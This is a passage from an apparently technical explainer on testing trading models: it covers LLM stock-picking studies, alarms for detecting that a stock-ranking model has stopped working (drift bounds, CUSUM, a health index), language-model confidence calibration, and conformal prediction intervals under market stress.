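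When the prompt was a simple question, the portfolios beat the index by 0.35% a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. The margin rose to 2.24% with a detailed prompt that listed financial measures and their weights, and to 3.04% when a person also checked and corrected the answers.

The researchers recorded the scores before the returns happened, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes, and using a whole index limits the selection of stocks. The human-reviewed result is less reliable because some reviews continued past the first trading day of the month, so the reviewer could have known how prices had begun to move. The detailed prompt without review is the cleaner test, and only Gemini and Perplexity had significant gains in it.

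The ten-month test is also very short. The largest *t*-statistic among the 12 combinations of model and prompt was 3.13. With ten monthly returns, a single attempt would produce a value at least that far from zero by chance about 1.2% of the time. The probability of at least one such result in 12 attempts is as much as 15%. The description of the strategy includes no trading costs.

Li, Zeng and colleagues also report gains for their own system, FactFin, in which the language model writes the code for a trading strategy instead of making each trade. It beat buy-and-hold on all six assets in the year to June 2025, and gained 36.7% on Apple while the stock lost 3.4%. That year is after GPT-4o's cutoff, so the result passes the leakage test, but it fails the selection test because it covers only one year and six assets that the researchers chose themselves.

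The strongest surviving result comes from a narrower use of language models, scoring the sentiment of news. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained a series of models from scratch, each only on text up to a certain date. Portfolios based on their sentiment scores had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. With models whose training text included the test period, the ratio was 3.65, so leakage accounted for only a small part of it.

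*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by Sury, a finance academic at the University of Texas, offers a reason for the difference. A model that scores a document's tone works mainly from the text, while a model that predicts a share price can use information memorized in training. One group of his students had a strategy that "predicted" Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly but failed just past the model's training cutoff.

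A sentiment score can still be hard to turn into profit. In Wang's price data for 2026, a trader who acted on a headline an hour after it appeared made no measurable gain.

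## Detecting that a forecasting model has stopped working: a stock-ranking study

A strategy can pass fair tests and still stop working once trading begins. Profits and hit rates can take years to show that a small advantage has disappeared. A warning based on the model's inputs or its own uncertainty would be much faster because it comes with every forecast. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, tested such warnings on a stock-ranking model. The paper also proves that they fail when the market changes but the inputs still look normal.

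### The ranking model

The model uses LightGBM, a decision-tree method like CatBoost. Every trading day it ranks up to 100 AI-linked US companies by its forecast of how much each share will beat a Nasdaq-100 fund over the next 20 trading days. Its 39 inputs include past returns, volatility and trading volume. Sanderink simulated the forecasts from February 2016 to February 2025, refitted the model every month on earlier data only, and reserved the period from January 2024 for a final test. The median daily RankIC was 0.091 before 2024 and 0.017 in the test period.

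The stock-ranking model is not a language model and reads no news. The proof still applies to language-model agents because it concerns what anyone can learn from inputs without outcomes. The measured results carry over less easily because they come from about 84 forecasts a day, while an agent that trades three stocks has far fewer outcomes to check.

### Predicting the error for each stock

Sanderink trained a second tree model to predict how wrong the first would be about each stock. The error is the distance between the stock's rank by forecast and its rank by actual return, both as percentiles. If the first model puts a stock at the 90th percentile and its return lands at the 40th, the error is 0.5. The second model learned from the errors of earlier months. Its inputs included the forecast, the stock's volatility and general market conditions.

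The predicted errors were somewhat useful for comparing stocks, as their daily correlation with the actual errors averaged 0.19. They were a poor guide to position size, because their correlation with the strength of the forecast was 0.62. The model's ranking of a stock at the 95th percentile can be off by up to 0.95, while a ranking in the middle can be off by at most 0.5. An agent that cut every position with a high predicted error would therefore mostly cut its strongest bets.

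The daily average of the predicted errors was nearly useless as a signal to stop trading, even though it rises when the second model expects large errors on most stocks. The reason applies to every alarm of this kind.

### Why an alarm that uses only inputs can fail

Suppose the link between inputs and returns changes overnight, but the inputs keep the same distribution. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of one day's inputs, for all stocks together, before the change, and *P*₁ the distribution afterwards. An alarm reads the inputs and either sounds or stays silent. If *A* is the set of inputs for which it sounds, then

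- false-alarm rate = *P*₀(*A*)
- detection rate = *P*₁(*A*)

If *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the same, these two rates are equal for every set *A*. An alarm that sounds on 5% of the days when the model works will also sound on 5% of the days when it doesn't, which is no better than chance. This holds whether the alarm uses the average predicted error, the highest one or a more complex formula, because each formula only picks a different set *A*. Randomizing the alarm does not help either, since a given input triggers it with the same probability before and after the change.

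When the inputs do change, the alarm can have some power, up to a limit:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose volatile days make up 20% of days before the change and 30% afterwards, and nothing else about the inputs differs. The distance is 0.10, so an alarm with a false-alarm rate of 5% can sound on at most 15% of days after the change. An alarm can also combine evidence from many days, and its limit then depends on the distance between the distributions of whole sequences of inputs.

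Researchers on drift already knew the basic result, as Sanderink acknowledges. It holds only if the joint distribution of inputs across all stocks stays the same, not just each stock's own distribution. If every stock's volatility looks normal but the stocks begin to move together, an alarm could detect that. In markets, outcomes also become part of later inputs, since a return that the model failed to forecast is in next month's price history. The bound does not apply to a program that stores its forecasts and compares them with later prices, because that program is monitoring outcomes.

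### AUROC and the main comparison

Sanderink compared alarms by their area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad day has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good day, with ties counting as half. Suppose two bad days score 0.4 and 0.7, and three good days score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The bad day scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

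A day is good if the RankIC of the forecasts is above zero, and about 66% of days were good. The alarms in the table did not all have the same task.

| Warning signal | Question | AUROC, whole period | AUROC, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted error | Will today's ranking fail? | 0.55 | 0.75 (84 days) |
| Rule based on the VIX, an index of expected market volatility | Did the ranking from 20 days ago fail? | 0.45 | 0.50 |
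| Health index, mostly recent ranking accuracy | Did the ranking from 20 days ago fail? | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Early partial outcomes | Has ranking accuracy broken down? | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The health index starts with a weighted average of the RankIC of past forecasts, in which recent results count most. It then subtracts points when the inputs drift or when two ranking models disagree. The full index scored 0.721, only slightly better than the 0.715 for the RankIC average alone.

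The gap between 0.55 and 0.72 is partly due to testing the average predicted error on the current day's ranking and the index on the ranking from 20 days earlier. When both signals were tested on the earlier ranking, the average predicted error scored 0.53 and the index 0.72. When both were tested on the current day's ranking, they scored 0.55 and 0.52. Over the whole period, then, neither signal helped an owner much in deciding whether to trust that day's forecasts.

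The index does well on the older rankings because consecutive results are similar. Two 20-day forecasts made one day apart share 19 days of returns, and the correlation between one day's RankIC and the next was about 0.87. Sanderink therefore calls the 0.72 a measure of persistence. It shows that the index follows the model's recent state, but not that it can predict the model's next failure.

The VIX figures look unreliable. The paper puts the VIX at the 97th percentile of its past year, on average, in the first half of 2023, but the index was mostly lower then than in 2022. If the percentile scale is reversed, the correct AUROC would be 0.55 instead of 0.45, which is still close to chance.

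Sanderink also tested the bound on image recognition, where the researcher controls the change. In the first test, blur, noise and other distortions altered the images. The average predicted error over each set of 10,000 images identified the sets with unusually large errors with an AUROC of 0.955. A second test shuffled only the correct labels, which changed the classifier's errors but not its inputs. The AUROC fell to exactly 0.500. This had to happen because the alarm never received the labels, so the test illustrates the proof without adding evidence for it. With disagreement between two classifiers as the alarm, the AUROC also fell, from 0.999 to 0.500.

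### The delay in a 20-day forecast

The bound does not apply to outcomes, but the outcome of a 20-day forecast is not complete for 20 trading days, or about a month. Averaging adds to the delay. The average in the health index has a half-life of 30 trading days, so a result loses half its weight in that time.

Suppose the RankIC drops from 0.09 to −0.05 overnight. The first full result from after the change arrives on day 20. After *n* more days, the average is 0.09 − 0.14 × (1 − 2^(−*n*/30)). It falls below zero when *n* is about 45, which is about 65 trading days, or roughly three months, after the change. An agent that trades daily would have acted on 65 bad rankings by then.

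Sanderink shortened the wait by scoring each ranking on only the first five days of returns. This partial RankIC is available 15 trading days before the full one. In the paper, *k* = 5 is the number of days in this early window, and κ is the CUSUM setting that textbooks often call *k*.

### CUSUM with a worked series

CUSUM stands for cumulative sum. The algorithm adds up small shortfalls until together they are too large to be chance. With *x* as the day's partial RankIC, μ₀ as its normal average and κ as an allowance for noise, the total on day *t* is

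*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + μ₀ − *x*ₜ − κ).

The alarm sounds when the total passes a set boundary. Sanderink set κ to half the standard deviation of the partial RankIC and chose the boundary so that it gave false alarms about 10% of the time before 2024.

If the normal average is 0.08, the standard deviation 0.10 and the boundary 0.35, then κ is 0.05, and each day adds 0.03 − *x* to the total.

| Day | Partial RankIC | Added | Total |
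|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.04 | +0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 | −0.08 | +0.11 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| 7 | −0.10 | +0.13 | 0.30 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.09 | 0.39 (alarm) |

Even the worst value in the series, −0.10, is less than two standard deviations below normal, so a check on single days would probably not have raised an alarm. The allowance lowers the total on ordinary days, but the total can't go below zero, so a long good spell does not delay a later alarm.

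On the same question, the CUSUM scored 0.80 and the slower average of full results scored 0.71, with a similar share of false alarms. The CUSUM also did better from 2024, scoring 0.78 against 0.69. The most relevant cases are 21 breakdowns before 2024 that came without a visible shift in the inputs. The CUSUM caught 10 of these and missed 11, while the slower average caught 5. When both caught a breakdown, the CUSUM was typically 25 trading days earlier.

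### How small a decline an alarm can detect

The breakdowns in this test were large, but a gradual loss of skill is much harder to detect, for the same reason that a hit rate takes years to judge. With *N* stocks, the daily RankIC has a standard deviation of about 1/√*N* from chance alone. A drop of Δ equals two standard errors after about 4/(*N*Δ²) independent days. For 86 stocks and a drop of 0.028, that is about 60 days.

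But the daily values are not independent. If consecutive values have a correlation φ, the wait grows by a factor of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). Sanderink uses φ = 0.847 here, so the factor is about 12 and the wait is about 720 trading days, or nearly three years. To detect the drop within 30 days, the owner would need about 2,070 stocks. With 86 stocks, the owner could detect only a drop of at least 0.137 in that time. That is larger than the model's normal skill, so the ranking would have to become worse than random.

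### What stopping cost

Sanderink then used the health index to decide when to trade. The simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and sold short the ten lowest-ranked, and it held nothing while the index was below a threshold. A fuller version also gave volatile stocks smaller positions and cut the weight of the 15% most uncertain stocks by 30%.

| Rule | Sharpe ratio, whole period | Largest loss, March to July 2024 |
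|---|---|---|
| Always trade | 2.73 | 7.4% |
| Trade only when the index is healthy | 1.93 | 7.4% |
| The same, with both changes to position sizes | 1.88 | 6.7% |

Stopping alone cost a great deal and did not reduce the loss. The fuller version reduced it by 0.7 percentage points, a difference based on three monthly returns.

The index kept the portfolio out of the market on 47% of days. Sanderink describes the reported 80% precision as the precision on bad days, but this can't be right, because the index would then have correctly flagged more bad days than there were. The figures fit if 80% is the share of good days among the days with trading. In that case, about half of the days without trading were also good, which helps explain the lower Sharpe ratio.

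Ranking accuracy and profit can also differ, because the portfolio depends on 20 stocks at the ends of the ranking, while the RankIC covers all the ranked stocks. In 2024 the RankIC was poor but the simulated portfolio still made money. Sanderink argues for the rule because it ties trading to evidence that the model works, and because an owner with several strategies could move the money to another one instead of holding cash. That may justify the rule's cost, but the study did not test it.

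Reducing positions gradually as the index fell did worse than stopping completely. It cut losses in crises by about 60%, but its Sharpe ratio from 2024 was −0.34, compared with 0.93 for the fuller version, because positions stayed small during the recovery. The 0.93 comes from only five months of returns.

### The limits of the study

All of these returns are simulated, and they are far too high to be realistic. After adjustment for standard risk factors, the portfolio that always traded earned 87% a year. Sanderink drew up the list of AI companies with knowledge of the years after 2022 and applied it back to 2016, so the choice of stocks uses future information, as in Wang's test. The list also covers only one theme.

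The ranking model also failed its final test. Its median RankIC from 2024 onward was 0.017, below the minimum of 0.04 that Sanderink had set. The test period lasted only 14 months, and the design of the alarms already reflected the kind of failure that occurred during it.

The comparison across eight periods of crisis and calm is suggestive at best, and the proof does not depend on it. The health index was right in seven periods and the VIX rule in five, a difference that chance could easily produce. The seven include 2018, which counts as a success because the index's average value was above the threshold, even though the rule based on the index stopped trading on 62% of days that year.

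### Input-shift tests

Despite the bound, a test for unusual inputs can be useful, because many real breakdowns do come with a change in the data. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how the values of an input are spread across bins in the training data and in recent data. If *q* and *p* are the old and new shares in a bin, then

PSI = Σ(*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*).

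If there are only two bins and the share of high-volatility stocks rises from 20% to 40%, the PSI is 0.2 × ln 2 + (−0.2) × ln 0.75, or about 0.20. Sanderink's monitoring system flags the model for review above that level.

In the study, a combined drift score gave some warning, 10 trading days ahead, that the accuracy average would fall to a low level (AUROC about 0.64). But 23 of the 39 breakdowns came without a raised drift score in the preceding 20 days. Checks on incoming prices, such as those that would have caught the false Microsoft crash, can also miss these breakdowns, because correct and ordinary data passes them.

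Input tests also raise alarms about harmless changes. Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, note that a shift may only move the data further into a region where the model is already right, so retraining would waste money. Methods that track the model's errors are less prone to these false alarms, but they need the actual outcomes. The researchers' method, TRIPODD, measures how much each input reduces the error in an older and a newer window of data. It reports drift and identifies the input if that reduction changes by more than it would if the data were randomly reshuffled between the two windows.

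In spring 2026, Sanderink's system was running on new data with simulated money, and what happened shows how hard it is to interpret an input alarm. On 13 March, the PSI for recent volatility was 1.93, nearly ten times the review level. The ranking had been poor all quarter, with an average RankIC of −0.145, and a retrained model took over on 30 March. Three days later, the US government announced broad tariffs. In the first week after the announcement, the RankIC was −0.604, but the score derived from the health index was still just above its warning line. The score fell below the line on 13 April, and the system cut its positions to about 15% of normal size.

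The input alarm went off almost three weeks before the tariff announcement, so it could not have detected the announcement's effects. Retraining did not prevent the next failure. This was a single episode with four weekly forecasts, and Sanderink uses it only to show that the alerts worked as designed.

Recognising a crisis is also different from predicting one. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, treats the market as a mix of calm and crisis periods. The rise in a model's error after launch is then

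(crisis share after launch − crisis share in training) × (error in a crisis − error in calm times).

If a model gets 45% of its calls wrong in calm times and 55% in a crisis, and the crisis share rises from 10% to 40%, its error rate goes up by 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points. On 25 years of share-index data, a version of this calculation had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual gaps, but only when Poudel used the crisis share that later occurred. Estimates made before launch were unreliable. The inputs could be used to identify crisis days, but not to reliably predict how many were coming.

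### Shadow models

A shadow model is a simple second model that the owner refits often on recent data and compares with the model in use. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) explains how to interpret the comparison on new outcomes.

| Model in use | Shadow model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Clearly better | The world has changed, and the model in use is out of date |
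| Poor | Also poor | A fault in the inputs, the outcome records or the program |

In a market, the second row could also mean that nothing in the data currently predicts returns, in which case retraining would not help. The comparison is still useful because the health index can't distinguish an outdated model from an unpredictable market.

Katz, who leads a forecasting team at Airbnb, also gives a rule for acting on the evidence. Retrain when

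probability of a real change > cost of an unnecessary retraining / cost of keeping an outdated model.

In one of his examples, retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated model costs $500 a day. An outdated model left in place for 20 days would cost $10,000, so a 10% probability of a real change is enough to justify retraining. The rule is useful when the cost of errors is easy to estimate. For a trading agent, the cost of an outdated model depends on how much skill the model had, which is the hardest quantity to measure.

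Katz's worked examples use travel bookings and shop promotions, where recent data predicts the near future much better than it does for share prices. A shadow model fitted to a few months of returns will often differ from the old model because of noise. In the experiment with hidden names and dates, several agents lost money by reversing their forecasts to fit the most recent year. The owner should therefore judge the shadow model only on outcomes that came after its last refit, which again means waiting for the forecast horizon to pass.

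### A language model's stated confidence

Language-model agents can also state how confident they are, and a drop in that confidence is another possible warning. But if the prompt contains no record of past forecasts and their outcomes, stated confidence is based on inputs alone, so the bound applies to it. When the market changes but the prompts look the same, average confidence will not fall.

Including past outcomes in the prompt removes this barrier but does not guarantee a useful warning. Alpha Arena's prompts included the account's return, yet stated confidence appeared unrelated to results in that small contest.

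Results on ordinary questions are also discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested leading models of the time on prediction-market questions whose answers became known only after the models were trained. Every model was overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a forecaster who always gave the average rate of "yes" answers. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst calibration; longer reasoning can raise a model's confidence without adding evidence.

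*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a small forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. Its stated probabilities were nearly right below 50% but too high above it. Forecasts made with 93% confidence were correct 70% of the time, and those made with 75% confidence were correct 44% of the time. An agent that trusted the 93% figure might pay 80 cents for a contract worth $1 if the forecast is right, expecting to gain 13 cents, but it would lose 10 cents on average.

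The same model's confidence did help separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.76, but this fell to 0.59 on questions from one news source, Al Jazeera. The researchers got better-calibrated probabilities from the model's internal activity than from its answers. This corrects the overconfidence, but the internal activity also depends only on the prompt, so it can't reveal a change that doesn't appear there.

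A model's confidence can become less reliable when its inputs change. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that find names, such as those of companies, in financial text. For one model, the AUROC for detecting its mistakes from its confidence fell from 0.92 on familiar text to 0.63 on news and 0.62 on tweets. Its confidence lost most of its ability to flag mistakes on unfamiliar text, where a user would need it most. This confidence came from the model's internal probabilities rather than from a confidence level the model stated, and finding names is much easier than forecasting prices.

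According to Xu and colleagues, asking a model the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agree works better than asking how confident it is. However, the repeated answers are still based on the same inputs. The agent's explanations are no substitute. Ren and colleagues cite a financial classification test in which the models' stated reasons did not match the inputs that had driven their answers.

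A more modest use of confidence is to choose between forecasts while conditions stay the same. Ren and colleagues describe FinAbstain, a system that lets an agent decline to forecast when it has too little evidence. The forecasts the agent still made became more accurate.

An owner can also check a model's stated confidence against outcomes by recording each forecast and its result. Overconfidence as large as the 8-billion-parameter model's would show quickly. If forecasts made with 93% confidence are right only 70% of the time, about 20 independent forecasts would usually be enough to reveal the gap.

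## Prediction intervals that fail in market stress

An agent can also use its past errors to put a margin around each forecast. The resulting range, called a prediction interval, should contain the outcome a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The share of outcomes that actually fall inside the intervals is their coverage. Conformal prediction is a popular way to set the margin because it works with any forecasting model and does not require errors to follow a bell curve. But the margin is based on past errors, and errors in calm months are a poor guide to errors in a crisis.

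### Setting the margin from past errors

Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe the standard recipe:

1. Fit the model on the first part of the history.
2. Let it forecast a later part, and record the size of each error.
3. Find the size that 90% of these errors stay under.
4. Put that margin on both sides of the next forecast.

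Step 3 includes a small correction. When the *n* past errors are sorted from smallest to largest, the margin is the error at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 19 errors, it is the 18th smallest. If that error is 2.4 percentage points and the model forecasts a rise of 0.5%, the interval runs from −1.9% to +2.9%.

The guarantee assumes that the next error is exchangeable with the 19 old ones, meaning that reordering the 20 errors would not change their joint probabilities. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are sorted from smallest to largest. It stays within the margin if it takes one of the first 18 places, so the probability is 18/20, or 90%.

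The order of days matters in markets because volatile days tend to follow volatile days. A margin based on a quiet year will be too narrow in the first weeks of a crash, even if the forecasts are no more biased than before. Changing the agent's prompt or language model can also break the condition, because the old errors then come from a different forecaster.

### Adjusting the margin after each outcome

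Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a version that reacts to misses. It replaces the fixed 10% with a working level α*ₜ*, and the margin is the size that a share 1 − α*ₜ* of past errors stay under. After each outcome, the program updates the level:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ × (α − miss*ₜ*).

Here α is the target miss rate, miss*ₜ* is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of the adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005.

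| Day | Outcome | Level for the next day | Share of past errors the next margin covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.100 | 90% |
| 1 | Hit | 0.105 | 89.5% |
| 2 | Miss | 0.060 | 94% |
| 3 | Miss | 0.015 | 98.5% |
| 4 | Hit | 0.020 | 98% |

Intervals therefore widen quickly and narrow slowly. If errors followed a bell curve, the margin after day 3 would be about 48% wider than at the start. The level would need 17 hits in a row to return to 0.10. A miss on day 4 would have pushed the level below zero, and the formula would then have given an unlimited interval, which contains every possible outcome.

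This feature gives the method a guarantee that holds for any data. The level can never go more than one step below 0 or above 1, so the average miss rate must approach the target in the long run. When the level starts at 0.10, the average miss rate over *T* days differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γ*T*). With γ = 0.05 and a year of 250 trading days, that is 7.6 percentage points. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, reaching a similar limit takes about ten years. A larger γ shortens this time but makes the intervals fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès later tuned γ over time in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022).

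Their first paper tested the method on forecasts of 12 stocks' daily volatility. The method's average coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, while the fixed method failed badly in some cases, such as for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

Stocker and colleagues compared several methods on simulated data. Each series had 300 points for fitting the model, 300 for collecting errors and 300 for testing, and they repeated the experiment 50 times. In one scenario, the average of the series jumped by one standard deviation of its random noise at the first test point, while the forecasting model stayed the same.

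| Method | Coverage after the jump (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | About 84% |
| Only the last 50 errors before the jump | 81% |
| Adaptive, with three values of γ | Near 90% |
| Error list refreshed with new errors | Near 90% |

Using only recent errors did not help, because all 50 came from before the jump and the program never replaced them. Two versions that gave recent errors more weight also stayed near 90%, which is surprising because the paper describes them as using only errors from before the jump.

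The simulation's coverage figure is an average over all 300 test points, so it does not show how many intervals missed in the first days after the jump. Two-year averages have the same weakness. If half of the daily intervals missed in one month, a 500-day average would fall by only about 1.7 percentage points.

### Coverage on stress days

Suppose an agent's prediction intervals are meant to cover 90% of outcomes. If they cover 92% on nine days in ten and 72% on the rest, overall coverage is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, which meets the target. But on the bad days the intervals miss 28% of outcomes, almost three times the intended 10%.

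Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, found this pattern in market data. They used the HAR regression to forecast the next day's price range, the gap between the highest and lowest price, for 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large US stocks. They set the margins from the latest 250 errors, about a year's worth, with the adaptive update at γ = 0.005. The test covered 3,520 trading days from 2012 to 2025, of which 156 counted as stress days because the VIX had been at 30 or above on the previous day.

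| Days | Number | Coverage, funds | Coverage, stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,520 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| VIX below 20 | 2,634 | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| VIX from 20 to 30 | 730 | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| VIX of 30 or above | 156 | 75.8% | 77.6% |

On stress days, almost a quarter of the prediction intervals for the funds did not contain the actual value, but an owner who checked only the first row would have found nothing wrong.

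Without the adaptive update, coverage on stress days was only 69.9% for the funds and 72.7% for the stocks. The update helped, but it was too slow. At a miss rate of 24%, a γ of 0.005 lowers the level by an average of 0.0007 a day. The 156 stress days fell into 13 episodes of about 12 days each, so the level would fall by less than 0.01 in an average episode. Adding the VIX to the forecasting model did not help, with coverage at 74.6% for the funds and 76.4% for the stocks.

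Han and Lin blame the limited memory. When stress returned after a calm spell, only about 10% of the stored errors came from earlier stress days, and in three cases none did. They therefore tried other ways of choosing errors and compared the results by the interval score, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for misses. With a target miss rate of 10%, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the interval. Lower scores are better.

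| Errors used on stress days | Coverage, funds | Coverage, stocks | Width, funds | Interval score, funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 250 | 75.8% | 77.6% | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| Latest 125, plus up to 48 older ones from stress days | 84.8% | 86.2% | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| A separate store for each VIX level, 250 in total | 88.6% | 88.2% | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Latest 125, plus all older ones from stress days | 90.1% | 90.9% | 4.2 | 6.9 |
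| Latest 250, with more weight on recent days and similar VIX levels | 90.1% | 90.2% | 4.3 | 6.4 |

Widths and scores are roughly in percent of the price. Every method kept overall coverage at about 90%, so a developer could not have used it to choose between them.

The method in the last row had no access to old crises, yet its coverage on stress days was on target. Its formula moves the margin towards the largest stored errors when few of those errors come from similar days, so extra caution may work as well as a longer memory. The differences between the better methods are uncertain, because there were only 13 episodes and the funds and stocks went through the same ones. The gap in coverage between stress days and other days is better established, with a 95% interval of 4 to 28 percentage points for the funds.

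Prediction intervals can also cover too few outcomes for certain stocks, not only on certain days. In *When Alpha Breaks* (2026), a study of a stock-ranking model, standard intervals with a 90% target covered 98.2% of outcomes for the third of stocks with the lowest predicted errors but only 78.0% for the third with the highest. Dividing each past error by the error predicted for that stock brought coverage in all three groups to between 89.6% and 90.4%.

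### Margins that follow the regime

A short list of stored errors follows the market closely but gives a noisy margin, while a long one mixes old conditions with new ones. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) shows that if the distribution of errors drifts smoothly, the best list length grows with the two-thirds power of the length of the history, so eight times as much history calls for a list four times as long. In tests on 99 series, this approach beat using the full history in 86% of comparisons. A crisis violates the assumption of smooth drift, however, and the errors that best describe it may be ten years old.

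Regime-aware methods instead choose past errors by how similar the market was then to the market now. *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (Schmitt, 2026) applies this idea to value at risk, a loss limit that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, here 1%. It gives each past error a weight that falls with the error's age and with the difference between market volatility at the time and today. The test used a broad US share index from 2018 to 2024, and the table covers the most volatile fifth of days, about 350. The basic forecast set the loss limit from the last 500 days of returns.

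| Method | Days above the limit (3.5 expected) | Average limit over the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 8 | 4.6% |
| Weights by age only | 4 | 4.9% |
| Weights by age and regime | 3 | 5.2% |

The adaptive method widens its limit only after misses have occurred, so it has several misses in each new crisis. Weights based on volatility change the limit as soon as volatility rises. The higher limit costs money because it forces a bank or fund to hold more capital or smaller positions. A difference of a few days could be luck, but the methods ranked in the same order on average across 16 other US portfolios. With a better basic forecast from a GARCH model, which already follows volatility, every method had a miss rate below 1% on the most volatile days, and the regime weights only made the limit more cautious than necessary.

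*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) combines regime weights, three other kinds of weights and an adaptive update, and tests the result on 48 economic and financial series. Average coverage was 89.0%, against 78.1% for the standard method and 88.4% for the adaptive method. The regime weights contributed little. Removing them made the interval score 0.7% worse, while removing the adaptive update made it 11.8% worse. On the seven daily financial series, such as the S&P 500 and the oil price, the self-tuning method from Gibbs and Candès had the best scores, and Oancea's method ranked fifth of seven methods.

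Oancea's method also needs at least 100 to 200 past errors and a short forecast horizon. For forecasts 12 steps ahead, its coverage fell to 84.2%. At that horizon, the standard method had better interval scores than every adaptive one, because the outcomes that should correct the margin arrive too late. The stock-ranking model's 20-day forecasts have the same delay. In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, Sabashvili (2026) similarly found that a plain method with a rolling list of errors beat the adaptive one on forecasts of monthly sales up to a year ahead.

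Another approach is to try to anticipate the change. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, use a model that estimates which state a series is in. Their method keeps a separate list of errors and a separate level α for each state, then combines the intervals for the most probable states. On hourly road traffic, coverage was 92.4%, against 87.1% for the standard method and 90.0% for the adaptive one, with intervals about 36% as wide as the standard method's and 28% as wide as the adaptive one's. On electricity demand, coverage was 91.2%, but the adaptive method reached 89.8% with intervals on average a third as wide as Sun and Yu's.

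None of the six datasets was financial. Unlike market crashes, the day and night shifts in traffic and electricity demand follow a schedule. Sun and Yu note that their method learns slowly when changes are frequent or unpredictable, because it needs enough observations in each state. Mislabelled states did less harm. In simulations where half of the state labels were wrong, coverage stayed at about 90% and the intervals became up to 11% wider.

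### What a run of misses means

A run of misses is evidence that conditions have changed, but short runs also happen by chance. If each daily interval has an independent 10% chance of missing, three misses in a row will occur in about one year in five, and four in a row in about one year in 45. Runs are more common in practice because volatility clusters, which makes misses cluster too.

Average coverage is a poor guide to how many times in a row a prediction interval will miss. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026), one method tested on Google's share price had 92.5% coverage but missed 17 times in a row at its worst. Another had 93.2% coverage and never missed more than twice in a row.

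If misses fall both above and below the intervals, the market has probably become more volatile, but if they all fall on one side, the forecast itself may be biased. Five misses in a row would fall on the same side by chance one time in 16 if both sides were equally likely.

An agent that holds shares loses money only when the price falls. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) points out that a two-sided interval gives no separate guarantee for the loss side. With a 90% interval, the price could therefore fall below the lower end 10% of the time, when the owner expected about 5%. An agent that uses the lower end as a loss limit needs a separate margin for that side.

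A widening interval means that recent errors were large or, in a regime-aware method, that the market resembles earlier periods with large errors. An owner can respond by holding less. For example, an owner willing to lose $200 if the price falls by the full margin can hold $10,000 of a share when the margin is 2%, and $5,000 when it is 4%. Holding less limits risk but does not necessarily improve returns. In *Conformal Kelly* (2026), which used interval widths to set position sizes, coverage carried over but the economic benefit did not.

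### Correct coverage without skill

Conformal prediction can give correct coverage even when the forecast is useless, because the margin grows to fit the errors. Suppose returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, and three models forecast them.

| Forecast | Typical error (standard deviation) | 90% margin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change every day | 1.000% | 1.645% | 90% |
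| A skilled forecast, with a correlation of 0.05 with returns | 0.999% | 1.643% | 90% |
| Random guesses that vary as much as returns | 1.414% | 2.326% | 90% |

The random forecast's weakness shows only in its interval, which is 41% wider than that of the no-change forecast. The forecasts without skill in the index-futures test would also reach 90% coverage if their margins were wide enough. An owner should therefore compare an interval's width with that of the no-change forecast at the same coverage.

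Even in this comparison, the margins with the skilled forecast and with no forecast differ by only about 0.1%. If the skilled model lost its advantage overnight, its coverage would fall from 90% to about 89.9%, too little for an owner watching the intervals to notice. Because misses depend on outcomes, they can reveal some changes that an input check cannot, but they mostly measure the size of the errors. A trading agent's profit depends on a small advantage in predicting direction, which has almost no effect on that size.
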